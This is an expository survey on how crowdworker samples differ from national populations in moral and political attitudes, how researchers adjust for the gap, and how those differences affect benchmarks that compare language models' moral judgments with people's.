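Barrett and colleagues' findings give more reason to doubt that results from Americans hold worldwide than that results from American crowdworkers hold for other Americans, who share many of the same norms. But Barrett and colleagues also cite a study in which American Christians gave more weight to intentions than American Jews did. Religion may therefore affect how much weight Americans give to intentions, and Mechanical Turk workers were much less religious than the American public. A study of crowdworkers could correctly show that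 intentions matter to Americans in general but give a wrong estimate of how much.

### Who took part

Of the about 20,000 Awad and colleagues' visitors who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32, and 73% had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious, averaging 25 on a religiosity scale from 0 to 100. Bago and colleagues recruited through university participant pools and online platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their participants were on average 26 years old, and about two thirds were women. In one Many Labs 2 experiment, 4,599 of the 8,000 participants were undergraduates.

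One of the two largest projects had more men and the other more women, so neither sex alone can explain the lower approval of the footbridge sacrifice. Both samples were young, however, which may affect the size of the gap in approval between the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Awad and colleagues cite research which found that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices had risen over the past few decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. If approval in the switch dilemma has risen less, the gap is wider among older people, and a young sample underestimates it for the whole population. Every country's sample could share this error, so agreement between countries would not reveal it.

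The same caution applies to *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, which repeated a study in which people judged harm more leniently when it was a by-product of an action. The effect appeared among both 314 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and 46 students in Hong Kong, with estimated sizes of 0.46 and 0.47 standard deviations. The margins of error were wide, with one interval running from 0.18 to 0.75, so the closeness of the two estimates is partly due to chance.

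Ahlenius and Tännsjö came closer to testing the public with a survey that, according to Awad and colleagues, used random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, Russia and China. Like the website's visitors, respondents approved of the sacrifice more often in the switch dilemma than in the loop dilemma. Chinese respondents approved less often than Americans in all three dilemmas, and Chinese visitors to the website also approved less often than American visitors.

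Thus both the order of these two dilemmas and the direction of a difference in levels between countries appeared in both random and volunteer samples. This is better evidence than agreement between two volunteer samples, but it doesn't establish that the differences are the same size in both kinds of sample. Differences in levels between countries can also appear in one study and not another. In 2016 Arutyunova and co-workers reported that Russians approved less than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but Ahlenius and Tännsjö's larger survey, published in 2012, had found no such difference between Russians and Americans.

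## How crowdworkers' moral and political attitudes differ from the public's

Average answers differ between countries, and also between crowdworkers and other people in the same country. To measure the second difference, Berinsky and colleagues surveyed 551 American workers in February and March 2010 and compared them with two samples from the American National Election Studies (ANES). One was the 2008 ANES survey, which interviewed a random sample of Americans face to face. The other was a web panel from 2008 and 2009 that a survey firm had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. The worker survey used the panel's wording. The face-to-face figures below are weighted to match the population, but the panel's are not.

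| | Workers | Web panel | Face-to-face survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32 | 50 | 47 |
| Women | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Black | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Average years of education | 14.9 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| Never married | 51% | 14% | 26% |
| Own their home | 47% | 81% | 66% |
| No religion | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| Party (7 = strong Republican) | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.70 |
| Ideology (7 = strong conservative) | 3.39 | 4.30 | 4.24 |

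The workers were about 14 years younger than the people interviewed face to face, which probably explains why so many of them were single and renting. They were also much less religious and more liberal. The two groups differed by 0.85 points on the ideology scale but only 0.22 on the party scale, so balancing a worker sample by party alone could still leave it too liberal.

The web panel was unusual too, even though it began with random selection. About 90% of its members said they had voted in 2008, compared with 71% of the workers and 70% of the people interviewed face to face. The workers were also closer than the panel to the face-to-face sample in average education.

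### How the workers changed after 2010

The platform's workers remained young and liberal in the years after 2010, but the balance of men and women changed. Women made up 60% of the workers in 2010. Huff and Tingley (2015), in *Who are These People?*, describe a pool of 15,584 workers who had taken their surveys over several years, and 54% of them were men. Their average age was still 32, and their average ideology was 3.35 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as in 2010. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, in *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, also found too many men among about 1,000 workers in July 2014, along with too many young, white, highly educated and liberal people.

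Berinsky's team compared workers in 2010 with people surveyed one or two years earlier. Huff and Tingley avoided this time gap by asking 2,706 workers and 1,300 respondents in the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey the same questions in autumn 2012. The annual survey uses matching and weighting to represent American adults, but Huff and Tingley compared the two samples without weights.

Younger workers closely resembled the national survey's younger respondents in party, voter registration and intention to vote. Older workers differed more from respondents their age. They were more liberal, less likely to vote and less interested in the news. Researchers therefore can't assume that the few older workers on the platform hold opinions typical of their age group.

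The two samples differed much less in where people worked and lived. The share employed in each of 14 occupational sectors differed by less than six percentage points, and about 90% of both samples lived in urban areas.

Coppock and McClellan compared a sample from another platform, Lucid, with the 2012 ANES. On nine of 11 demographic measures, the Lucid sample came closer to the ANES average than the workers Berinsky's team had recruited did. The Lucid sample was 52% female, for example, and averaged 14.2 years of education.

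Much of this advantage came from quotas, which can balance only the traits a researcher chooses. The three online opt-in samples compared by Pew Research Center (2023) all used quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. A sample can meet these quotas and still have too many people without a religion, and religion may matter more for questions about sexual morality than any of the traits in the quotas.

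All of these profiles are historical, and Mechanical Turk has closed. Its balance of men and women changed within about five years, which is a good reason not to apply an old profile to Prolific or any other current platform.

### Six policy questions

Berinsky's team also asked the workers about six policies. The table gives the share in favour of each.

| Policy | Workers | Web panel | Face-to-face survey |
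|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment banning gay marriage | 16% | 31% | not asked |
| Prescription drug benefit for seniors | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Universal health care | 48% | 42% | 51% |
| Citizenship process for illegal immigrants | 38% | 43% | 49% |
| Higher taxes on people making more than $200,000 | 61% | 55% | not asked |
| Higher taxes on people making less than $200,000 | 6% | 7% | not asked |

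The workers and the web panel differed most on gay marriage, the most clearly moral of the six issues. The workers were about half as likely as panel members to support a ban, as one would expect from a sample with so many young, liberal and non-religious people.

The other answers don't fit a general liberal shift. Workers were less likely than either comparison sample to support a citizenship process or the drug benefit, both of which liberals generally favour. Their support for a citizenship process was 11 points lower than in the face-to-face survey, far more than chance would easily produce. Similarly, workers in the welfare experiment showed lower support for spending on the poor.

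Age is a plausible reason why the workers supported the drug benefit less, since it would go to people much older than the typical worker. Berinsky's team suggest this explanation, but also point out that the workers answered after months of argument over Barack Obama's health reform. Age may also explain why the workers in Mullinix and colleagues' loan experiment supported forgiving student debt, which would help younger people, more than the national sample did.

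The samples hardly differed on some questions. Crowdworkers' support for higher taxes on people making less than $200,000 was within a point of support in the panel, and their support for universal health care was within about three points of support in the face-to-face survey. In Mullinix and colleagues' experiments, the samples also hardly differed on the DREAM Act and last names after marriage, although a researcher who knew only that the workers were liberal would probably have expected gaps on both.

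(Berinsky's team report that neither tax question differed significantly between the workers and the panel. For taxes on people making more than $200,000, however, the gap is nearly six points, about 2.4 times the standard error implied by their published figures, so it probably wasn't chance.)

The size of a gap also depends on the survey used for comparison. Workers' support for universal health care was six points higher than the web panel's but three points lower than the face-to-face survey's, so even the direction of that gap depends on the comparison. On all three questions asked in both surveys, the panel was five to nine points less supportive than the face-to-face sample. The face-to-face survey did not ask about gay marriage. If the panel was also more conservative than the public on that issue, the true gap between the workers and the public was smaller than the 15 points measured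 against the panel.

The gap between workers' answers and the public's varies by question. It was largest on same-sex marriage, which divides people by both religion and ideology. Ideology alone doesn't predict the size of the gap well, because it also divides people on health care and immigration, where the gaps were smaller. No single correction would work for all six questions. Moving every answer in a conservative direction would bring workers closer to the panel on same-sex marriage but further from it on citizenship.

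### How researchers adjust the answers

A researcher can try to remove these differences by controlling for a trait such as age, which means comparing workers with members of the public of the same age. If the gap between workers' and the public's answers to a question then shrinks, the difference in age accounted for part of it. Controlling for education, religion and politics as well leaves only the gap between workers and members of the public who are alike in all these respects.

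Levay and colleagues found that easily measured traits accounted for much of the difference between crowdworkers and the public. Coppock and McClellan also cite the study as showing that the two samples gave quite different answers on average, but that after a modest adjustment, the correlations between people's answers to different questions were similar in both. A worker sample could therefore overstate support for gay marriage and still give a good estimate of how closely that support relates to other opinions.

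Controlling for crowdworkers' traits explains a gap between their opinions and the public's, but doesn't by itself estimate public opinion. To estimate it, Goel and colleagues used model-based poststratification, which estimates opinion in many small groups and then weights each group by its share of the population. They asked their workers 49 questions, including ones on abortion, gay marriage and taxes. All the questions came from the General Social Survey (GSS) or Pew Research Center telephone polls, so they could compare each adjusted result with one from a population sample. They excluded workers who failed either of two attention checks.

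In the first of three steps, they divided the population into 53,760 cells, each a combination of sex, age group, race or ethnicity, education, party, ideology and vote in the 2012 presidential election. A thousand workers can fill at most about 2% of these cells, so simply averaging the answers in each cell would have left almost all cells without an estimate.

In the second step, they fitted a regression model to each question to predict a person's answer from the seven traits. The model combines the estimated effect of each trait, so it gives an estimate for every cell, even those with no workers. For example, an estimate for conservative women over 60 without a high-school diploma draws on the answers of other conservatives, other women, older workers and less educated workers.

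Finally, they weighted each cell's estimate by the cell's size:

population estimate = Σ (N × ŷ) / Σ N

N is the number of people in a cell, ŷ is the predicted share of them who give the answer, and the sums run over all cells. The cell sizes came from the 2012 exit poll, because the census does not record party, ideology or vote.

After the adjustment, the workers' answers differed from the GSS or Pew answers by a median of 7 percentage points. Two simple random samples of 1,000 people would typically differ by only one or two points, so the adjustment left a substantial error on many questions.

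The comparison surveys also have errors. Goel and colleagues found that GSS and Pew estimates differed from each other by about as much as the adjusted worker estimates differed from them. Response rates for telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, according to a study that Goel and colleagues cite. A 7-point difference may therefore come partly from errors in the benchmark. But these similar gaps don't show that the adjusted worker survey was as accurate as the GSS, because two surveys can be equally far from a third without being equally far from the truth.

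Whether an error of 7 points matters depends on how the estimate will be used. Goel and colleagues argue that for most questions, most people would have reached the same broad conclusion from either kind of survey, and that the worker survey cost less than a hundredth as much as the GSS. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to learn whether a large majority approves of something. But a much smaller error could mislead someone who is checking for a narrow majority, or scoring a language model by how closely it matches human answers.

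### Gay marriage, from the raw share to the adjusted share

The figures Berinsky's team published can be used to calculate how much adjusting for religion alone could narrow the gap on gay marriage. Among the workers surveyed, 15.6% supported a constitutional ban and 58.2% had a religion. In the web panel, 30.7% supported a ban and 86.9% had a religion.

Religion would explain as much of the gap as possible if every worker who supported the ban had a religion. Support among religious workers would then be 26.8% (15.6% divided by 58.2%). If religious people made up 86.9% of the sample, as they did in the panel, overall support would be 23.3% (86.9% of 26.8%).

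| Estimate | Support for a ban |
|---|---|
| Workers, raw | 15.6% |
| Workers, adjusted to the panel's share of religious people | 23.3% at most |
| Web panel | 30.7% |

This adjustment could close at most about half of the 15-point gap. Under the more realistic assumption that 5% of non-religious workers supported the ban, the adjusted share would be 20.8%, closing only about a third of the gap.

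The remaining difference has several possible causes. Religious workers were probably younger and more liberal than religious panel members, and they may have been less devout. Protestants also outnumbered Catholics by less among the workers (about 13 to 10) than in the panel (about 17 to 10). Adjusting for age, ideology and religious practice as well would probably close more of the gap. Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys, and adjusting for the workers' traits cannot remove that part of the difference.

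### Why a gap can remain

An adjustment can correct only for the traits it includes. The weights that Mullinix and colleagues used left out politics and religion, and closed less than half of the gap between the samples' control averages in both the ideology experiment and "With God on Our Side". Goel and colleagues' model included party, ideology and past vote but not religion, so it could miss differences on abortion or gay marriage between religious and non-religious people who were otherwise alike.

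Workers can also differ from other people who share their measured traits, as Clifford and colleagues found for liberals. Giving liberal workers less weight reduces the resulting error but doesn't remove it. If liberals made up a quarter of the public, and liberal workers were 8 points more likely than other liberals to approve of something, a sample with the right share of liberals would still overstate approval by 2 points. On the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, Kahan raised the same concern about conservatives who join Mechanical Turk.

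Older crowdworkers are scarce, and Huff and Tingley found them to be unusually liberal, so weighting a sample by age would give their liberal views more influence. Goel and colleagues had so few workers over 60 that they added a straight-line trend in age to their model so that they could estimate older people's answers partly from the pattern among younger workers. The estimate then depends less on a few individuals, but it will be wrong if opinion changes more sharply among the old than the trend predicts.

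Weighting crowdworkers to match exit polls can introduce another error. Exit polls cover only voters, while the GSS and Pew also interview people who didn't vote. If voters and non-voters with the same seven traits hold different opinions, or if the two groups differ in their mix of traits, the weighted results will misestimate the opinions of all adults, even if the workers are perfectly typical of people with their traits.

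Survey researchers disagree about how much to trust adjustments to convenience samples. Mullinix and colleagues quote a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which advised in 2010 against using online panels that were not randomly selected when the goal is to estimate population values accurately. They also cite a 2014 article in which Rothschild and the statistician Andrew Gelman defended newer polling methods. Coppock and McClellan recommend Lucid for many experiments but advise against using it or any other convenience sample to describe a population. They acknowledge, though, that very unusual samples, including one of Xbox users, have sometimes produced accurate estimates after adjustment.

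An adjustment's success on one question is weak evidence that it will work on another, because the gap between crowdworkers and the public varies so much between questions. If the General Social Survey (GSS) already asks a question, a researcher can check the adjusted estimate against the GSS figure or simply use that figure. No such figure exists for a newly written moral dilemma, so the only way to find out how far the crowdworkers' average is from the public's is to put the dilemma to a population sample.

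## Language models tested on how judgments change between conditions

A skewed human sample distorts some comparisons between language models' moral judgments and people's more than others. Some evaluations use a contrast from the human data, which is a difference between conditions, such as the drop in approval when a bystander has to push someone, while others use a level, which is a mean, a share or the majority's answer.

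In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. They scored the predictions by how closely they matched the distribution of people's answers, which tests the levels of those answers rather than how they change between conditions.

A language model can pass a test of how judgments change between conditions but fail a test of how often people approve in each condition. Suppose a model approves of diverting the trolley 60% of the time and of pushing the man 12% of the time. In the standard Mechanical Turk sample, 74% and 26% approved. The model matches the sample's 48-point gap, but its approval is 14 points too low in both dilemmas.

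A claim that a model's judgments shift as people's do may be about the direction of the shift, its size, or which moderators make it larger or smaller. In the paired comparisons of crowdworkers with national samples, no effect was significant in opposite directions in the two samples, so a crowdworker sample is usually good enough to test a claim about direction. Effect sizes agreed less closely, and most of the studies were too small to establish whether moderators worked the same way in both samples.

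### Moral stories from psychology papers

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested both the judgments language models make and how those judgments change between conditions. They collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 with a question about what caused an event and 62 with a question about whether an action was morally permissible. For each story, 25 people on a crowdsourcing platform answered yes or no.

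To measure agreement, Nie and colleagues labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They gave each model's answer one of the same three labels. GPT-4 did best on the moral stories, matching the human label 41.9% of the time. That is a weak result, because 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%.

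These labels depend heavily on who answered. If 65% of all workers on the platform would say yes to a story, 60% or fewer would say yes in more than a third of random groups of 25 workers, and the story would count as ambiguous. Asking more workers would reduce that error, but not any error from workers saying yes more or less often than the public would.

Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each of five moral factors changed the answers, using the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For personal force, for example, they compared the average share of yes answers in stories that involved force with the average in stories that did not. They did this separately for people and for each model. The table shows the results for four factors. For the fifth, whether the action targets the source of the danger or its potential victims, no model showed a clear tendency, though some seemed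 to lean one way.

| Factor | People tend to approve more when | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | the act requires no force | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shifted as people did |
| Role of the harm | the harm is a side effect | No model showed a clear shift |
| Who benefits | the person acting is also saved | Claude v1 shifted as people did; ChatGPT and GPT-4 shifted the opposite way |
| Avoidability | the harm would have happened anyway | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 shifted strongly in the human direction |

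All of these models are several generations old, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

Nobody randomly assigned the factors to the stories in this study, so its AMCEs are not experimental contrasts. Stories that involve force may also differ from the rest in how many people are in danger or how vividly the author describes the death. Psychologists originally wrote many of the stories to vary one factor at a time, but averaging over all 62 stories loses part of that control.

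The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 62 stories. If approval varied between stories with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and a factor split the stories evenly, the AMCE would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Many Labs 2 found that human judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect differed by only 11 points. A model could have the same tendency and still show no clear shift in a sample this small.

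Whether using different participants would change how a model compares with people depends on the factor tested. Personal force lowered approval in all three country clusters that Bago and colleagues studied, so a model that ignores force would probably differ from people in any of them. There is no comparable evidence for the finding that people approve more when the action also saves the person acting. If that tendency were weak or absent in the public, GPT-4's opposite shift would depart less from human judgment than it seems to.

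The choice of prompt can also matter. Nie and colleagues told one version of GPT-3.5 to answer as various invented people, and its agreement with the human labels on the moral stories ranged from 18.5% to 37.1%. Adding the sentence "James is a consequentialist" raised the same model's agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%. An evaluator who recruits a population sample but tries only one prompt may therefore fail to address the larger source of error.

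### Choices about self-driving cars

The Moral Machine website is best known for dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which a visitor chooses which of two possible accidents should happen. The people and animals at risk vary randomly between dilemmas, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute, such as being young, is an experimental contrast.

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave dilemmas of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and compared the results with those of human participants. The models broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and for saving more lives, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in some respects. The models differed more from people in the strength of their preferences. People's preferences were milder, and Takemoto suggests that models may make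 more uncompromising decisions.

That difference in size may partly come from comparing one model with an average over many people. Suppose 85 people in 100 always spare the younger person and the other 15 always spare the older one. On average, they favour the young by 70 points. A model that always sided with the majority would favour the young by 100 points and look more uncompromising than people, although each person was just as consistent. Careless answers would lower the human figure further.

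Takemoto's human reference sample consists of volunteers who found a website and answered its trolley dilemmas, and they were mostly young and male. A representative sample of the public would very likely still prefer saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, so Takemoto's main findings on the direction of preferences seem safe. The preference for sparing the young could be weaker in an older sample, however. A model that matched the public's preference on age could then appear to favor the young too little when compared with the website's visitors.

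The choice of reference sample matters even more when researchers expect a model's answers to vary with culture. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested whether models' preferences in several languages reflected those of people who spoke each language. It reports that the models' preferences changed with the language and sometimes differed strongly from people's. Differences between countries can be small compared with differences between young and old people within a country, so a test like this needs samples that represent each country's speakers, and website visitors may not be representative.

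Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier methods and found that the way researchers presented the options had confounded the results. Even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the models' answers. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

Randomising the order of the two accidents only partly corrects for a model's tendency to pick the first one. A model that always picked the first would show no preference for any attribute, because the larger group would come first half the time. If a model picked the first in half of the dilemmas and saved the larger group in the rest, its measured preference for saving more lives would be half its real one. An evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model gave less weight than people to the number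 of lives, and changing the human sample would not correct the error.

### Omission bias and the wording of the question

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on two possible biases. One is omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better outcome. The other is a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of what the question asks.

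The first study by Cheung's team used 22 realistic dilemmas and a US sample of 285 people that the team describes as representative. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the rest set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. According to the abstract of an earlier preprint, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and the team prompted them to give advice and also to answer as a research participant would.

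The models were more altruistic than the participants in the first kind of dilemma, and in the second they had a stronger omission bias, usually endorsing inaction. The team then ran a second study, with 490 participants in the preprint, and found the omission bias again. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not. A model with this tendency could recommend an action under one wording of the question and advise against it under another.

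Cheung and colleagues probably did not draw their "representative" sample at random. Prolific's website lists the article in a catalogue of research, which suggests that the participants came from Prolific. If so, they were volunteers, even if the sample was matched to the national population.

The finding on altruism compares how often models and people make the generous choice, so it depends on how generous the human sample is overall. If people on Prolific were less generous than the public, the comparison would overstate how unusual the models are.

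Omission bias can be measured as a level or as a contrast. The level is the share of dilemmas in which people choose to do nothing, which depends partly on how attractive the outcomes are. The contrast compares how often people choose the same outcome when it requires an action and when it requires none. Suppose people choose to save the larger group 55% of the time when they must act and 65% when they need only stand by, while a model does so 30% and 85% of the time. The omission bias is then 10 points in people and 55 in the model. If the human sample were 10 points too willing to save the larger group in both cases, the human bias would still be 10 points. Even a sample that doubled the human bias would not change the conclusion that the model's bias is larger.

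The conclusion about yes-or-no wording is even less likely to change with a representative sample. The Prolific participants showed almost no effect, while the models leaned towards "no". Survey researchers usually worry about the opposite bias, in which some respondents agree with whatever a question proposes. If such respondents were more common in the public than on Prolific, people would lean towards "yes" and differ even more from the models. An evaluator also doesn't need human data to see that a model contradicts itself when it answers "no" both to doing something and to not doing it.

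According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning models to behave as chatbots may introduce or amplify these biases. This claim is about how developers build models, so a different human sample would hardly affect it.

### What moves a yes-or-no answer

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated why models' answers change with the wording. A "yes" is a verdict, a particular word and often the first option listed, so if a model's decision changes when "Do you approve?" becomes "Do you oppose?", any of the three could be responsible. Huang therefore varied the verb, the order of the options and their labels independently, and tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, in 23 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering.

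In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a rule for the greater good. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, chose that course 91 points less often when doing so required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the words themselves and 21 to their order, since "yes" came first in that test and the model tended to choose the last option. When "no" comes first, the two effects oppose each other and the gap falls to 49 points.

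GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, seemed nearly unbiased by the same measure, with a gap of 8 points that could be due to chance. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced their order. In this test, Luna favoured whichever option approved of what the question proposed, by 42 points on the same scale. Reversing the question alone would have missed this, because a bias toward approval and a bias toward the word "yes" or "no" can conceal each other.

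Huang shows human answers only for context, so none of these findings depends on a human sample, but they matter when comparing a model's contrast with a human one. If the answer format shifts a model towards "no" by the same number of points in both versions of a story, the shift cancels in the subtraction, as a constant error in a human sample does. But a model that says "no" almost every time has little room to change its answer. This floor effect will make its contrast small even if the change in the story matters to its judgment.

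Avoiding yes-or-no answers may be better. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify them. These classifications agreed well with the models' ratings on graded scales (median correlation 0.87).

### Predicting the results of national experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 476 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments run on nationally representative US samples. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer in each condition, then subtracted one condition's average from the other's to get a predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

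*Nature* published a later version of the study in July 2026, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions remained accurate for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised those results. Several models with freely available weights also did well.

The predicted effects had a serious error in size. They were about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary. The high correlation can't reveal a uniform exaggeration of this kind. Human forecasters exaggerated effects in the same way, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*

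Careless participants could explain part of the model's exaggeration, since they shrink the effect measured in people, while simulated participants always take in the treatment. But about half of the participants would have had to ignore what they read to halve the effects. That is unlikely in national samples, so much of the error probably comes from the model itself.

This evaluation uses differences between conditions and already draws on national samples, so a crowdworker version is hypothetical. In Coppock's comparison, the effects among crowdworkers correlated at 0.85 with the original effects. If GPT-4's errors were unrelated to how the crowdworker results differed from the national ones, its predictions would correlate with the crowdworker results at about 0.72, or somewhat more after allowing for chance errors in the national results. GPT-4 would still appear to predict well which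 treatments have larger effects, but a narrow advantage over human forecasters might not hold with crowdworkers.

Conclusions about effect size depend more on which human sample the model is compared with. The median effect among Coppock's workers was 66% of the original, so predictions that were twice the original effects would be about three times the workers' effects. For some experiments, effect sizes differ even between online samples. In Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues' study, the framing effect in the disease problem was three times as large on Prolific as on Mechanical Turk, so a prediction between the two would be too small for Prolific and too large for Mechanical Turk.

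### Later tests and other experiments

GPT-4 has predicted effects well in at least one experiment outside that collection. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested it on a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. These effects all came from one study, so they are weaker evidence than the 70 experiments about how well GPT-4 predicts effects on new topics.

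Predictions were less accurate when the treatments were harder to simulate. The *Nature* version also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that each compare many treatments. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions about experiments in real settings, where people may not know they are being studied. Accuracy was about 78% over 276 experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it was lower for studies of gender and of non-Western countries.

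Models also tend to exaggerate effects when they replace human participants. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated published psychology and management experiments with models and reported standardised effects two to three times as large as the human ones. The models produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the original study had found none.

Part of this excess may arise because researchers usually standardise an effect by dividing it by the spread of the answers. Suppose a change in a story lowers ratings by half a point among both people and simulated participants. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points for people's answers and 0.5 for the model's, the standardised effect is 0.33 for people and 1.0 for the model. Evaluators should therefore compare the raw shifts too. A narrow spread also makes tiny differences statistically significant, which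 may help explain why some effects appeared in the models' answers but not in the original studies.

The exaggeration varies between models. *LLMs in the Lab*, a 2026 preprint, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on a mathematical reasoning task and a social judgment task. It found that all three reproduced the direction of the human effects, but Gemini consistently exaggerated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human effect sizes. A correction that worked for one model could therefore fail for another.

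Researchers can also use a model's predictions alongside human answers instead of replacing participants, as *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) proposes. They can then use the human answers to correct the size of the predicted effects, but the corrected effects will hold for whatever population those answers represent. If the answers come from Prolific, the correction improves the model's predictions about people on Prolific.

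### Whether the same moderators matter

The evidence that language models reproduce interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, is much weaker than the evidence that they reproduce the direction of effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that in the experiments from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Some of the missing interactions may never have been real, because the original studies may have been too small to detect them reliably.

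Hewitt's team also checked how well GPT-4 predicted effects within demographic groups. It did well overall, but Bickley reports that its accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican participants. Most treatments in survey experiments move different groups by similar amounts, so a model that predicted the same effect for every group would score well without having learned which groups react more strongly.

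A more demanding test would use experiments in which one group clearly reacts more than another. Even then, whether a model appears correct could depend on the human sample. For example, a model that predicted that accuracy reminders affect older people more would agree with the Lucid and YouGov samples but seem wrong when compared with Mechanical Turk data.

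## Language models tested on how often they agree with people

When researchers score a model by how close its approval rates are to people's, any error in the human rates affects the score. Suppose the approval rate for some act is 70% for model A, 50% for model B, 68% among crowdworkers and 52% among the public. Model A would then score better than model B against crowdworkers but worse against the public.

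| | Distance from workers (68%) | Distance from the public (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (70%) | 2 points | 18 points |
| Model B (50%) | 18 points | 2 points |

An evaluator who recruited crowdworkers would conclude that A is much closer to human judgment, but with a population sample they would conclude that B is.

The halfway point between the two models' approval rates is 60%. Any human figure above that is closer to A, and any figure below it is closer to B. The ranking reverses because 60% lies between the workers' figure and the public's. If B approved 90% of the time instead, the halfway point would be 80% and A would be closer to both samples.

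Switching from one sample to the other can change a model's distance from people by at most the gap between the samples, which is 16 points here. One model's lead over another can therefore change by at most 32 points. A model with a larger lead would stay ahead in either sample, but few leads between good models are that large.

### Majority labels

The simplest way to score a model is to count how often it gives the same answer as most people. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. For the short everyday scenarios, Mechanical Turk workers wrote one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. The model's task is to identify which stories describe clear wrongdoing.

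The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues had other workers relabel the examples, and generally kept an example only if at least four of five agreed. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one.

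Hendrycks and colleagues checked for cultural differences by having ten workers in India relabel each short scenario in the everyday-morality test. The majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. Scoring a model by the Indian labels could therefore change its result on these scenarios by at most 6.1 points. This agreement is reassuring for scenarios that one group of workers had already found clear, but both groups came from Mechanical Turk, so it provides little evidence about people who never joined the platform.

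*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each area, leaving out many that a reader could settle without moral judgment. Three annotators labelled each item, from a group of five with a broadly Central European background. The table gives the share of items on which each model matched the majority label.

| Model | All items | Everyday morality | Justice |
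|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 91% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 94% | 88% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3% | 93% | 85% |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9% | 92% | 73% |

The top three models are almost tied. Claude leads ChatGPT by about three items, so changing the labels of two items that Claude got right and ChatGPT got wrong would reverse their order. With three annotators per item, chance alone could change two labels. If 70% of possible annotators would say yes to an item, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators would say no about 22% of the time.

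On one justice item, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for having sold him a nice truck. All five annotators, who had similar backgrounds, thought this reasonable, while the three leading models did not. The models' answers count as errors, but the annotators' agreement doesn't establish what the public thinks of the claim.

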